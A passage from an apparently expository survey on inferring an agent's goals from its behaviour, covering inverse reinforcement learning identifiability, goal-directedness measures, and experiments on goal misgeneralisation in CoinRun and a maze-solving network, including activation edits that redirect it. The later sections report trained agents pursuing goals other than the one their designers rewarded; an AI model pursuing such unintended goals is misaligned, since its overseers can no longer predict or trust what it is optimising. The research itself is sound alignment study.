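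The practical harm can be large. Armstrong and Mindermann use an earlier result about *regret*, which is how far a policy falls short of the best one for a given reward function. Whatever an AI does, its regret for some reward function is at least half the largest regret possible for any policy and any reward function. Without assumptions about the planner, the observer cannot rule out that reward function.

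### Why the simplest pair may be wrong

An obvious response is to prefer the simplest pair. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest program that outputs a description of something.

Running the planner on the reward function produces the policy, so no compatible pair can be much simpler than the policy. But a program that outputs the policy needs only a few more instructions to output any of the three pairs in the table. For example, the pair whose planner picks the action with the highest reward needs a loop that compares the actions and a rule that gives 1 to whatever the policy does. All three pairs are therefore about as simple as a compatible pair can be. Reversing the sign of both the planner and the reward in the intended pair also gives a pair of about the same length with the opposite goal.

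These steps hold for any programming language that can express a few basic operations briefly. Someone could design a language that gives the intended pair a one-character name, but that would build the answer into the language.

Choosing the simplest pair of planner and reward comes close to working for a program that actually plans. The shortest description of a Go program's policy may well be a search procedure plus the rules of Go. A pair whose planner ignores the reward would have to contain the same search and rules inside the planner, plus a little extra code to disguise them. The intended pair might then be the shortest, but only by the length of that extra code.

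Armstrong and Mindermann expect the intended pair to do worse for people, because it has to record exactly how irrational each decision is. In one experiment they cite, people changed how much they would pay for goods after thinking about the last digits of their social security numbers, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. The policy already records what people would pay, but the intended pair must also specify how much of each price was a mistake. People's judgements about this differ between cultures, and even the same person's judgements can change with the order of the questions. This part of the argument is informal, and Armstrong and Mindermann label its conclusion a conjecture. The part about opposite goals does not depend on it.

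They conclude that an observer needs *normative assumptions* about what agents are likely to value or what counts as approximately rational, and that observation alone cannot supply these. People often agree when they judge each other's preferences and mistakes, so they must share some of these assumptions. It is hard to see what assumptions an observer could use for a bacterium, since people have few intuitions about when a cell is making a mistake.

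### Kosoy's score

Vanessa Kosoy, who works on the mathematics of AI alignment, proposed a way to reject contrived goals. Her score favours a goal that is simple to state and that few policies would serve as well as the agent does. A 2022 proposal by three researchers working under Wentworth, *Finding Goals in the World Model*, adapts it to inferring a person's utility function. In its basic form,

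P(U) is proportional to 2^(−K(U)) / P(a random policy does at least as well by U).

Here U is a candidate utility function and K(U) is the length in bits of its shortest description. A goal's score falls by one bit for each bit in that description and rises by one bit each time the share of policies that do at least as well halves.

Two of the three pairs for the lamp do badly on this score. If every outcome is worth zero, all policies do equally well, so the goal gains nothing. If the lamp's rewards are all reversed, the lamp does as badly as possible, so every policy does at least as well. That goal also gains nothing, and it loses bits for its description. (The measure from MacDermott and colleagues gives such opposites the same score.)

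The remaining pair rewards the lamp for doing exactly what it does, and that goal is harder to reject. Over five steps, the lamp can face 31 histories of presses, so only one policy in 2³¹ matches it in all of them, and the goal gains 31 bits. If the lamp's rule takes 12 bits to state, the goal is 19 bits ahead, and this margin grows with every further step. For the same reason, if we observe a person for long enough, the best-scoring goal could be to act exactly like a copy of that person's brain.

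Kosoy's version avoids this by giving simple policies more weight. If random policies come from random programs, a rule of 12 bits turns up about once in 2¹² draws. The contrived goal then gains 12 bits and loses 12, for a score of zero. Hardly any other goal could score higher, because it would have to be simpler than the lamp's own rule, so the lamp has no significant goal.

A go program can score much higher. Checking who won a game is easy, but winning as often as a strong program takes either a very long list of numbers or a great deal of search. One of Kosoy's definitions therefore measures a policy's complexity by its running time and memory as well as its length. If only length counted, a short program that slowly searched every possible game would count as simple, and the goal of winning would add little to the score.

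The score gets round Armstrong and Mindermann's argument by assuming that an agent is good at achieving its goal. This is a normative assumption, as they would expect, though a fairly natural one. *Finding Goals in the World Model* makes the same assumption about people and lists several difficulties:

- The result depends on the priors over goals, policies and environments, and nobody knows which ones are right. A prior that favours simple environments would reward agents for doing well in very simple, unrealistic worlds.
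- A search for high-scoring agents might find chess programs, thermometers or evolution before it found a person.
- Simplicity and competence probably shouldn't have equal weight. The proposal suggests tuning the balance on simpler agents whose goals are known.
- People may not resemble maximisers of any simple utility function. The method would then return a goal whose best outcome the person would reject.

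The problem with evolution would also arise in Wentworth's challenge. An AI looking for the goals of four or five *E. coli* cells might identify natural selection as the more competent agent and conclude that the cells want descendants. The proposal tests the method only on a toy example with very small sets of goals, policies and environments, so it is unclear how well it would work on anything as complicated as a cell.

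### A driver with no memory

McGregor and colleagues hope that limits on an agent's resources will help to identify the natural attributions. They use a version of a puzzle from decision theory called the absent-minded driver. A motorway has an endless series of identical exits, and the driver wants to take the second one but can't remember whether any have gone by. A driver with a memory would pass the first exit and take the next. Without one, the driver can only choose a probability p of continuing, which is the same at every exit. The chance of taking the second exit is then

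p × (1 − p),

which is highest at p = 1/2, where it is 1/4. So among policies without memory, tossing a coin at each exit is the only best one. An imagined world can therefore specify a random policy once the observer takes the driver's limits into account. This might help with *E. coli*, which also has a short memory and can't sense which direction to turn.

However, once the driver has passed the first exit, the best action is to take the next one for certain, but the driver tosses the coin again. Value-laden filtering fails here because the beliefs attributed to the driver cannot update sensibly after the first exit.

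Limits on the agent also don't rule out contrived goals. If the lamp's policy beats every other policy in the world where deviation means doom, it also beats every other policy that fits in a small memory. An observer who chose the limits freely could also make them so narrow that only the machine's own policy satisfied them, which would make it the best permitted policy for any goal. The limits need to come from knowledge of the machine, and something like Kosoy's penalty is still needed for the imagined world.

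### Internal states as beliefs

Another approach puts conditions on what happens inside the machine. In *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*, Biehl and Virgo (2022) assume that the observer knows the machine's internal states and how they change. (A POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, is a standard model of a task in which the agent can't see the whole state of the world.) The observer assigns each internal state a belief, which is a set of probabilities for the hidden conditions of an imagined world. When an input arrives, the new state's belief must equal the old state's belief updated on that input by Bayes' rule. The machine's output must also be the best action for its current belief.

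Their example is a machine whose internal state is one number between 0 and 1, interpreted as the probability that a hidden condition is present. It outputs 1 if the number is below 0.1188 and 2 otherwise. Suppose that the number is 0.5, so the output is 2. In the imagined world, this action leaves the condition present with probability 0.5 if it was there before, and produces it with probability 0.4 if it was not. The probability is now 0.45. An input of 1 then arrives, which has probability 0.9 if the condition is present and 0.4 if it is absent. By Bayes' rule, the new probability should be

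0.45 × 0.9 / (0.45 × 0.9 + 0.55 × 0.4) = 0.648.

The machine's own update formula does not include hidden conditions, but it also moves the number from 0.5 to 0.648. The results also match for every other number and input, and an earlier result shows that the outputs are optimal for the task.

This requirement rules out some interpretations that fit the lamp's behaviour. The lamp has only two states, so it can have at most two beliefs, and it cannot believe that the woman grows a little more impatient with each press. Both earlier interpretations still meet the requirement. In one, the "on" state is the belief that she wants light, and the lamp aims to please her. In the other, it is the belief that she wants darkness, and the lamp aims to annoy her. In each case, the lamp's belief changes correctly after every press, and its output is the best one for its aim.

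The beliefs have to be consistent but need not be true, so we cannot use the lamp's actual surroundings to decide between the stories. Biehl and Virgo treat this as an advantage, because it lets an agent be wrong about the world. They also require exact Bayesian updating, which they acknowledge excludes approximate reasoning. This seriously limits how well the approach applies to cells and people, whose reasoning is approximate at best.

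### Ngo and Wentworth on approximation

Richard Ngo, another alignment researcher, objected to Wentworth's description of *E. coli* as approximately maximising utility. In the discussion under *Embedded Agency*, he called this use of "approximates" "so loose as to be deeply misleading", and compared it to describing the blue-minimising robot as a utility maximiser or a single neuron as a Bayesian reasoner. He also cited an essay of his own, which Wentworth summarised as arguing that nobody can observe what an agent would have done in other circumstances, so an observer cannot work out its utility function unless the function never changes and depends only on the current state of the world.

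Wentworth replied that this applies only to an agent whose workings are hidden, because anyone who knows the internal parts can work out what the agent would do in other situations. He agreed that von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem, the best-known one about utility, is a bad starting point because it assumes that the agent has preferences between lotteries with given probabilities. He prefers arguments that start from an agent nobody can exploit and derive the probabilities. These arguments show that at least one set of probabilities fits the agent, and possibly several, and they shift the focus to the agent's model of the world.

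The theorem on deterministic policies supports Ngo on this point. McGregor and colleagues give their observer all the counterfactual behaviour that Wentworth wants, yet every deterministic machine still maximises some utility function. Saying that a cell approximately maximises a utility function therefore tells us very little unless we restrict which functions count.

Wentworth's reply is stronger where he goes beyond behaviour and wants to find the agent's internal concepts and see what it computes with them, as researchers try to do when they look for goals inside neural networks. Opening the lamp would show a switch that changes position at each press and no part that stands for a woman or her wishes, so both stories about her would look like inventions. If a machine instead predicted her moods and compared several outputs before choosing one, the observer could check whether it chose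 the output it predicted would please her or the one it predicted would annoy her.

### Is there one right level of description?

An observer looking for a system's internal concepts has to decide how finely to describe the system. A commenter on another of Wentworth's 2019 posts suggested that *E. coli* has no single set of wants, and that people attribute wants to it because this is a convenient way to think about a complicated world. On this view, different models may have different advantages, with none clearly best.

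Wentworth disagreed. He argued that, in an unambiguous sense, some systems implement a given model of the world and others do not, and that some levels of description are natural regardless of the observer. His analogy was the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow, which leave out the motion of individual molecules and track only averages in each small region.

The commenter replied that several levels of description will fit. A person is fairly predictable, but so is a person together with their phone, and descriptions slightly more or less detailed than the usual one also predict fairly well. Choosing whichever predicts best would be simple but wrong, in the commenter's view. Knowing what someone wants also helps very little in predicting the exact words they will write, so choosing by prediction alone could eliminate the descriptions that mention wants.

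Wentworth answered that prediction is not the only criterion. The Navier–Stokes equations have what he called "closure": the average density and momentum in one region can be predicted from the same quantities in neighbouring regions and general properties of the fluid. If physicists also tracked the skew of the molecules' speeds, they might need more statistics to predict it. If they left out the density in some regions, their predictions elsewhere would fail. He expects that humans have a similar level of description, which includes their wants and has few close alternatives.

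Requiring closure would exclude many arbitrary descriptions, but a level can be closed without containing any wants. The lamp's current state and the button are enough to predict its next state, without any knowledge of the wiring or a goal. A description of *E. coli* in terms of receptor activity, methyl groups and tumbling may come close to closure in the same way, and it is the plain dynamical system that biologists already use. Wentworth may be right to expect that the natural level for people includes wants, but the fluid analogy gives no reason to expect the same of a cell.

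## Gridworld agents whose reward is known

Researchers can check an inference about a gridworld agent's goal, unlike one about the goal of *E. coli*, because they can write the agent's reward function themselves. They can then compute how an agent with that reward would act and test whether an IRL method recovers the reward from the behaviour alone.

*Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) traces the problem to the engineer R. E. Kalman, who asked in 1964 whether someone watching an optimal controller could recover the cost function it minimises. *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell, 2000) was one of the first treatments in machine learning. It assumes finitely many states and actions and a reward that depends only on the state, and describes all the reward functions under which the agent's policy is optimal.

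A reward of zero everywhere always fits the agent's behavior, because it makes all actions equally good. Ng and Russell's method avoids such answers by choosing the reward under which the observed policy beats its alternatives by the widest margin. This is a sensible convention, but other policies may be nearly as good under the agent's real goal.

A softmax agent with no rewards would choose at random, so any regular pattern in its behaviour rules out the zero reward. Other ambiguities remain even when the observer has exactly the right behaviour model.

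### Three states

In 1999, Ng, Daishi Harada and Russell described a way to change a reward function without changing what is optimal. It involves the *discount rate* γ, a number between 0 and 1 by which the agent multiplies a reward for each step it has to wait. Pick any number Φ(s) for each state s, and let

R'(s, s') = R(s, s') + γΦ(s') − Φ(s),

where s' is the state that follows s. This is called *potential shaping*. The agent gains γΦ(s') when it arrives in a state and loses Φ(s') when it leaves one step later. Discounting shrinks the later loss to γΦ(s'), so the two cancel.

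*Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) uses three states to show how this can mislead an observer. The agent starts at A and can reach C, where the task ends, either directly or through B. The numbers below are invented, with γ = 0.9, Φ(B) = 10, and Φ = 0 at A and C.

| | True reward R | Shaped reward R' |
|---|---|---|
| A to C | 5 | 5 |
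| A to B | 0 | 9 |
| B to C | 6 | −4 |
| Total through B, γ = 0.9 | 5.4 | 5.4 |
| Total through B, γ = 0.5 | 3 | 7 |

With γ at 0.9, the route through B is worth 5.4 under both rewards and the direct route is worth 5. Under either reward, a perfect agent goes through B, and a softmax agent with β = 1 does so 60% of the time. But the rewards suggest different goals. Under R, the agent goes through B to get what comes next, while R' rewards it for reaching B and penalizes it for leaving.

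Suppose the agent discounts because it has a 10% chance of breaking down after each step, and this risk rises to 50%. The agent should now go straight to C, since 5 is more than 3. An observer who had concluded that the reward was R' would still expect it to go through B.

Changing where the actions lead does less harm. If γ stays the same and the reward stays attached to the move from one state to the next, R' still gives the same optimal behaviour as R in any new layout. But Cao and colleagues, like many others, attach rewards to actions. Suppose the rewards in the table are for *aiming* at a state, and the floor becomes so slippery that an agent aiming at B ends up at C half the time. Aiming at B is then worth 0.9 × 0.5 × 6 = 2.7 under R, so the agent should aim at C. Under R' it is worth 9 − 0.9 × 0.5 × 4 = 7.2, so the observer again makes the wrong prediction.

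### A second environment

R and R' lead to different behaviour once the environment changes, so we can tell them apart by watching the agent in both environments. At γ = 0.5, a softmax agent with the true reward goes through B about 12% of the time, and one with the shaped reward about 88%. In general, the route through B has value 3 + 0.4 × Φ(B), so we can infer Φ(B) from how often the agent takes it.

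Cao and colleagues calculate how much of a reward function remains undetermined after observing an agent in a single environment. With n states and k actions, a reward function consists of n × k numbers. A softmax policy supplies only n × (k − 1) independent numbers, because the probabilities in each state must add up to 1, so n numbers remain undetermined, one per state. For any long-run values assigned to the states, exactly one reward function gives both those values and the observed policy.

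Two environments are provably enough to identify an agent's reward up to a constant if the agent has the same reward in both and its actions have sufficiently varied effects. The environments can differ in their discount rates or in where actions lead.

To illustrate this, they generated a random reward with 50 values for a world with 10 states and 5 actions, and computed the agent's exact policy at γ = 0.95. They then searched from six random starting points for a reward that would reproduce the policy. The rewards they found reproduced it almost perfectly but did not match the true reward. When they added the agent's policy at γ = 0.25, the searches consistently recovered the true reward up to a constant, apart from small numerical errors.

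Restricting the possible rewards can also help identify the right one. Suppose the reward depends only on the state and actions have deterministic outcomes. Call two states linked if there is a state from which the agent can reach either one in a single step. Cao and colleagues show that the reward can then be identified from one environment, up to a constant, if and only if chains of links connect all the states. This is useful only if the agent is in fact indifferent to how it gets from one state to another.

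These results assume that the observer knows the policy exactly. If the policies are estimated, small errors in them could lead to large errors in the inferred reward when the two environments are too alike. In simulation, the experimenter can also guarantee that the reward stays the same, which was not possible with the roundworms, whose inferred reward at 20 °C changed sign when they had been starved.

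### Small errors in the behaviour model

In all these examples the observer knew the discount rate, the effects of each action and the form of the agent's mistakes. Skalse and Abate study what happens when the observer is wrong about some of these. They compare two reward functions by how they rank all possible policies. The distance between the two functions is 0 if the rankings are the same, 1 if they are opposite, and about 0.5 for most pairs of unrelated rewards. A small distance guarantees that an AI optimising one reward will not score badly on the other.

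An error in β rescales the inferred reward, as in the mouse and cheese example, but leaves the ranking of policies unchanged.

Skalse and Abate prove that with any error in the discount rate or in the effects of actions, however small, no guarantee better than a distance of 0.5 is possible without restricting the rewards under consideration. This applies to both perfect and softmax agents.

One of their examples is a grid that wraps round at the edges and has a slippery floor. An agent that aims right moves straight right, diagonally up and right, or diagonally down and right, with equal probability, and the other directions work similarly. One reward gives 1 for any step that moves the agent right, including diagonally, and −1 for any that moves it left. Another gives −1 for a step straight right and 2 for a diagonal step to the right, with the signs reversed for steps to the left. Under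 both rewards, aiming right earns 1 on average, since the second gives (−1 + 2 + 2)/3 = 1, while aiming left earns −1 and aiming up or down earns 0.

Agents with these two rewards behave identically on the slippery floor. An observer who thinks the floor is dry will see the agent aim right and infer that it likes moving right. But if the agent has the second reward and the floor dries out, it will go left.

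Errors in the observed policy cause similar trouble. If an agent's preferences are very weak, its policy is almost random, and so is the policy of an agent with the opposite preferences. A small error in measuring the policy can then reverse the inferred goal. Requiring rewards to have some minimum size doesn't solve this, because shaping can raise a reward to that size without affecting behaviour.

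These results describe the worst case, so a single bad pair of rewards rules out a guarantee. In the three-state example, suppose the observer takes γ to be 0.89 when it is 0.9. The inferred reward would favour the wrong route at the true discount rate only if it gave more than 41 for going to B and less than −40 for leaving, when the true values are 0 and 6. A method that prefers small rewards would never return such a reward. Skalse and Abate accept that restricting the candidate rewards might avoid some of their negative results, but the restriction must not exclude the true reward.

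Most of this work also assumes that each step of delay reduces a reward's value by the same factor. People and animals may discount *hyperbolically*, so that a one-day delay reduces a reward's value more if it starts today than if it starts a year from now, and they may abandon a plan as a temptation gets closer. According to *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (2024), earlier papers had proposed IRL algorithms for such agents without establishing which rewards those algorithms could identify.

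### Learning how an agent goes wrong

An earlier paper by Skalse and Abate, *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022), mentions two ways to improve a behaviour model. Researchers can add known biases by hand or try to learn the model from data. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (2019), by Rohin Shah and colleagues, explores the second approach.

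As the argument about planners and rewards showed, a learner cannot infer both an agent's biases and its reward from behaviour alone. It could, however, first watch the agent in gridworlds where the reward is known, learn what mistakes the agent makes, and then assume that it makes the same kinds of mistakes elsewhere. A programmer can design a simulated agent so that this assumption holds.

Biases can even make a reward easier to infer. In an example from *Human irrationality* (2021), an agent near a hole can take a risk to go for one of two rewards, or it can move away. A rational agent moves away regardless of which reward is larger, so its choice doesn't show which one is larger. An optimistic agent takes the risk and goes for the larger one. But the observer has to know that the agent is optimistic, or they might conclude that it doesn't mind falling into holes.

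### A wide goal that looks narrow

Researchers can also use known rewards to test measures of whether an agent has a goal at all. One such measure is MacDermott and colleagues' *maximum entropy goal-directedness*, where entropy means randomness. For each level of success an agent might achieve at a goal, they find the most random policy that achieves it, so that their prediction assumes only the agent's goal and competence. These policies follow a version of the softmax rule, with a different β for each level of success.

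As for the mouse and the cheese, the score is how much better the best of these policies predicts the agent's actions than random guessing does. A perfect mouse scored 0.69 for its one decision. In longer tasks, the scores for each decision add up, so an agent can score far more.

If the goal is unknown, the method searches for the utility function that gives the highest score. MacDermott and colleagues tried this in CliffWorld, a grid of 4 by 10 squares. The agent starts in the top left corner and has to reach the top right, but a cliff runs along the top row between them. With probability 0.3, wind blows the agent one square further up than its action would take it. The agent gains 10 points at the goal, loses 10 on a cliff square, and loses 1 on any other square. They widened the goal from one square to four and computed the optimal policy each time.

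| Squares in the goal | Score for the true reward | Score for the best utility function found |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.8 | 34.3 |
| 2 | 21.4 | 32.1 |
| 3 | 16.8 | 33.6 |
| 4 | 18.9 | 35.4 |

All four agents are optimal, but the score for the true reward is much lower when the goal is wider. More policies do well at an easier task, so doing well at it is weaker evidence that an agent is trying to. The search kept finding high scores because the agent always heads for the nearest goal squares. A utility function that rewards only those squares predicts its path better than the true reward does.

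The method fails to recover the goal in three of the four cases, since another reward scores higher than the true one. Blocking the nearest squares and letting the agent plan again would reveal the mistake, because the agent would go to another goal square even though the inferred utility function gives it no reason to. In the one-square case, the search's result scored lower than the true reward, which a perfect search would have found. MacDermott and colleagues warn that their search can get stuck and gives only a lower bound.

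In another experiment, the agent acted at random with probability ε and otherwise optimally. At ε = 0.1, it scored 2.4 for the true reward and 26.1 for the best utility function found. At ε = 0.5, the scores were 0.2 and 2.9. MacDermott and colleagues expected the scores to fall as the agent became more random, but 2.4 is surprisingly low for an agent that follows the optimal policy at least nine times out of ten.

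The behaviour model is probably responsible, because this agent is as likely to step towards the cliff as to make a harmless detour. The softmax rule can allow for such steps only with a lower β, which spoils its predictions everywhere else. If this explanation is right, the wrong model of the agent's mistakes hides most of the evidence for the agent's real goal. Skalse and Abate's result that errors in β are harmless does not apply here, because the model is wrong about the form of the mistakes.

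MacDermott and colleagues also prove that if an agent's decisions affect one outcome only through another, the agent's score for the nearer outcome is at least as high as its score for the more distant one. For example, if a bacterium's swimming affects its descendants only through the places it reaches, it can never score higher for descendants than for places. The measure therefore cannot favor reproduction over reaching those places as the bacterium's goal.

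### Stones, black holes and a second mouse

Rajcic and Søgaard challenge this measure with several thought experiments. In one, they replace the mouse with a stone. The stone cannot move, so it has no way to get closer to the cheese, and its behaviour is trivially optimal. They worry that a definition based on optimal behaviour would make the stone a cheese-seeker.

MacDermott and colleagues already answer this in the original paper, where they prove that an agent scores zero for any goal it cannot affect. All policies do equally well on such a goal, so the most random one simply picks actions at random and predicts the agent's behaviour no better than guessing. Rajcic and Søgaard accept that this may deal with the example of the stone.

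They are less sure about a mouse facing a black hole that swallows it whichever way it turns. The proof requires that the mouse's decisions have no causal path to its utility, and whether such a path exists depends on how someone draws the model. But the definition gives zero either way, because if going left and going right have the same utility, a coin flip is again the most random of the equally good policies. The answer would change only if the utility function distinguished between ways of falling in.

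Rajcic and Søgaard reply that zero is also the highest score available in such a world, so every behaviour in it is equally goal-directed. MacDermott and colleagues can accept this, because they treat the score as a measure of evidence and say that a lack of evidence need not mean a lack of goals. Rajcic and Søgaard also mention a proposal by Tom Everitt and colleagues, which first measures what an agent can do and then how much of that capability it uses for a given task. This would help distinguish an agent that cannot reach the cheese from one that does not try.

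The original paper acknowledges the problem of granularity but does not solve it. If a grid contains one piece of cheese, the goals "this piece" and "any cheese" predict the same moves and get the same score. MacDermott and colleagues say the result depends heavily on which variables the modeller includes and how finely the modeller divides them. If the variables include the agent's own actions, every deterministic policy can get the maximum score, much as every deterministic machine is optimal in some imagined world. They avoid this by defining utility over other variables, such as the squares of the grid.

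In CliffWorld, the search favored a goal that was too narrow, which suggests that granularity can cause worse problems than a tie between candidate goals. Still, many of Rajcic and Søgaard's questions about the cheese could be tested by experiment, such as whether the mouse would chase a replacement piece and whether it would still go for cheese that it could only eat later. Finer distinctions will always remain, but an AI serving the mouse would need to settle only those that affect what the AI should do.

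MacDermott and colleagues do not address the objection about several agents. Rajcic and Søgaard put two mice in the grid that move at the same time, each able to smell the cheese and observe the other's decision. Each decision then depends on the other, which creates a loop that the causal model cannot contain. Letting the mice take turns removes the loop, but a mouse that sees the other move away from the cheese still has to work out whether its rival is bluffing or just has a poor sense of smell. Methods from game theory can handle this in principle, but the computation grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions.

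For a single measurement, it is simpler to hold one mouse's policy fixed and treat it as part of the other's environment, which makes the score well defined. The score may predict badly if the first mouse changes its policy in response, so Rajcic and Søgaard are right that the measure leaves out something important, but this omission does not make the score subjective.

### A menu of beliefs and desires

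Most of these agents know their surroundings. *Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories* (Doering, Malladi and colleagues, 2026) tested a method on simulated pedestrians that could be wrong about theirs. The pedestrians walk among 24 places, four in each of six categories, such as getting food or attending class. Each pedestrian has fixed preferences and may falsely believe that some places are closed. It picks a category, then a place in that category that it believes is open, and takes a nearly shortest path there.

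They trained a neural network on 2,040 of these walks by 15 pedestrians, giving it the correct preferences, beliefs and destination for each walk. After training, it had to infer all three from the current path and the pedestrian's earlier walks. The network first estimates preferences and beliefs, then predicts the destination using only these estimates and the current path.

With half of a new path visible, the network chose the right destination 36% of the time, against about 4% for a random guess. With the whole path visible it was right 56% of the time, and it did about as well on unseen pedestrians. A Bayesian method that assumed pedestrians take nearly shortest paths, as they do in the simulator, was right 35% of the time at the halfway point and 93% at the end. An observer with the right behaviour model could therefore infer many of the destinations the network missed from the full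 path.

The network recovered desires much better than beliefs. It classified 76% of beliefs correctly, but always answering "open" would be right at least 79% of the time, because no pedestrian in the standard set-up believes that more than 5 of the 24 places are closed. Its F1 score, which combines missed cases and false alarms, was 33% for the places that pedestrians believed to be closed. Always answering "open" would score zero on this measure, so the network had learned a little about beliefs.

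Doering and colleagues also edited the network's estimates halfway through a walk. Replacing the inferred desires with a pure preference for another category raised the combined probability of places in that category by an average of 34 percentage points. Marking the true destination as closed lowered its probability by only 1.5 points, or 2.4 for new pedestrians. Removing the belief estimate altogether changed the accuracy of the predicted destinations by less than one point.

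Even the better result for desires depends on a list of possible desires and beliefs that is fixed in advance and contains the truth, and on training the network with the correct answers. Doering and colleagues do not claim that behaviour alone would identify these states, and they leave the discovery of new categories to future work. If a pedestrian took a certain street to avoid a former friend, the network could only represent this as some mixture of the six desires and 24 beliefs, so it could predict the walk quite well and still be wrong about the reason.

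The fixed list also settles a harder question in advance, which is whether a change in behavior reflects a change in beliefs or in preferences. The network compares a pedestrian's usual destinations with their recent ones. If someone who often visits a café has stopped going, this is evidence that they believe it is closed. The inference works in the simulation because preferences never change there. A real person may have stopped going because they grew tired of the coffee, even though they know the café is open.

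## Trained neural networks whose training reward is known

In CliffWorld, a program calculated the best move for every square, so the agent's behaviour was optimal for its reward. A neural network trained by reinforcement learning is not guaranteed to behave optimally. It starts with random weights and tries out actions, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to make rewarded actions more likely. The designer knows what the reward was, but the network may pursue something else that earned the same reward during training.

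### A coin at the end of the level

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) gave the first experimental demonstrations of this. One used CoinRun, a simple video game in which the player starts at the left of a level and must get past monsters and other obstacles to reach a coin. Reaching the coin ends the level and gives a reward of 10, the only reward in the game. In training, the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall. A program generated many different levels, so the agents had to learn to dodge obstacles and could not just memorise a route.

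The researchers then put the coin in random places. The agents still got past the monsters, but they generally ignored the coin and ran on to the end of the level. Langosco and colleagues call this *goal misgeneralisation*, which means that an agent in a new situation keeps its skills but pursues the wrong goal.

In every training level, "get the coin" and "get to the right-hand end" required the same moves and earned the same reward. The rewards therefore did not favour either goal, and even a complete record of the training could not have shown which one the network was learning. Langosco and colleagues compare this to the identifiability problem in IRL. Unlike rewards that differ only in scale, the two CoinRun goals lead to different behaviour when the coin is not at the end, so moving it was enough to tell them apart.

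After the coin is moved, an agent can often get it without pursuing it, because the coin is often in the way of an agent heading right. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, repeated the experiment, and their agent got the coin in 59.13% of 50,000 levels. A program that only ran and jumped to the right got it in 55.50%. Armstrong and colleagues think the trained agent did slightly better because it had learned to avoid monsters and getting stuck. In one level, it kept jumping against the right-hand wall with the coin in plain view behind it.

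More varied training largely prevents the problem. Langosco and colleagues found that agents pursued the coin much more reliably when just 2% of the training levels had it in a random place. Rohin Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) and found that spreading the coins over the rightmost 20% of the level was enough for the agent to find coins anywhere. Both remedies require the designer to notice beforehand that the coin is always at the end of the level.

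Armstrong and colleagues tried to correct the goal afterwards. Their agent explored 50 levels with moved coins, without receiving any reward, and their algorithm produced two candidate reward functions, one for getting the coin and one for reaching the end. The agent could then show a person a high-scoring picture for each function, and the person's choice between them gave the one bit of information needed to pick the right function. After further training on that function, the agent got the coin in 71.70% of levels. The person's choice is a small example of the outside assumption that Armstrong and Mindermann argued an observer always needs. The method worked because the algorithm had already narrowed the possibilities to two, one of which was what the designers wanted.

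### A wall the agent could walk through

Moving the coin showed that the agent was not pursuing coins, but its goal could still have been either "go right" or "go to the wall at the end". Langosco and colleagues tested which it was by making the wall permeable. The agent reached the wall 114 times, and each time it went through and kept moving right.

They also looked inside the network. Their training method gives it two outputs: an *actor*, which chooses the moves, and a *critic*, which estimates how much reward is still to come and guides the actor's training. Someone trying to infer the network's goal would probably start with the critic. Its estimate was much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and across 950 images it showed no discernible difference between those with a visible coin and those without. When the wall was permeable, the estimate peaked just before the agent reached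 the wall, but the actor kept the agent moving through it.

The critic's estimates correspond to "go to the wall", while the actor's behaviour fits "go right". An observer who inferred the agent's goal from the critic would have predicted that the agent would stop at the wall, and would have been wrong all 114 times. People call the critic's output "value" because of its role in training, which doesn't guarantee that it describes what the finished agent pursues.

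Langosco and colleagues checked whether an agent with the wrong goal still counts as having a goal by applying Orseau and colleagues' comparison of agents and devices to simulated paths in a gridworld. When a policy went efficiently to the place where the goal used to be, the comparison gave odds of about 8 million to 1 that it was an agent. When a policy had only memorised one route and moved randomly elsewhere, it gave a 93% probability that the policy was a device. The comparison distinguished a policy with the wrong goal from an incompetent one, though the gridworld was small enough to list every possible goal square.

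### Eleven channels that follow the cheese

Langosco and colleagues also trained networks to find cheese in a maze. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) examines the internals of one of these networks. During training, the cheese was always in the top right 5 × 5 squares. When the cheese is elsewhere, the network sometimes goes to it and sometimes heads for the top right corner.

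Mini and colleagues examined about 5,000 mazes in which the paths to the cheese and the corner divide, so that the network has to choose between them. It reached the cheese in 71.4% of them. They used three distances to predict, with 82.4% accuracy, whether it would do so. One was the straight-line distance from the fork to the cheese, which mattered even after they allowed for the number of steps. Only the number of steps should affect an efficient cheese-seeker, since it cannot walk through walls. They conclude that the network has several goals, and that its surroundings determine which one it pursues.

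This network's tendency to go to the corner is more surprising than the CoinRun agent's tendency to go right. In CoinRun, "get the coin" and "go right" did equally well in training, but here going to the top right corner often missed the cheese, which could be in any free square of the region. "Get the cheese" therefore fitted the training reward better, yet the network still tended to go to the corner. An observer therefore can't assume that all of a network's goals would have earned the maximum reward in training.

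Mini and colleagues looked for the goal inside the network by examining its *activations*, the numbers it calculates on the way from a picture of the maze to a move. About halfway through the network, there are 32,768 activations, arranged in 128 *channels*. Each channel is a 16 × 16 grid that roughly corresponds to the maze. They picked out by eye eleven channels whose high values moved when the cheese moved.

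They then replaced the activations in these channels with ones recorded in a different maze. If the channels carry only the cheese's position, activations from a maze with the cheese in the same position should not change the network's behavior. Over 200 mazes, activations from a maze with the cheese in a different position changed the network's most likely move at the fork in 40% of cases, compared with 11% when the position was the same. The channels therefore mostly carry the cheese's position, but they also carry something else that affects the path.

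Mini and colleagues could redirect the network by changing a single activation. When they set one value in channel 55 to +5.5 in a maze without cheese, the network often headed for the corresponding part of the maze. They measured success by the geometric mean of the probabilities of each correct step on the way to the chosen square. In 13 × 13 mazes this was 0.647, and it rose to 0.695 when they edited all eleven channels. At 0.647 per step, the network would complete a ten-step route without a pause or wrong turn only about 1% of the time. Placing real cheese on the chosen square worked better than any edit, so the network must have other ways of finding cheese that the researchers had not identified.

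### Seeing the cheese and wanting it

Mini and colleagues also made the network ignore cheese. They recorded its activations at the starting square with and without the cheese, and called the difference the "cheese vector". When they subtracted this vector from the network's activations throughout the maze, the network became much less likely to turn towards the cheese at the fork.

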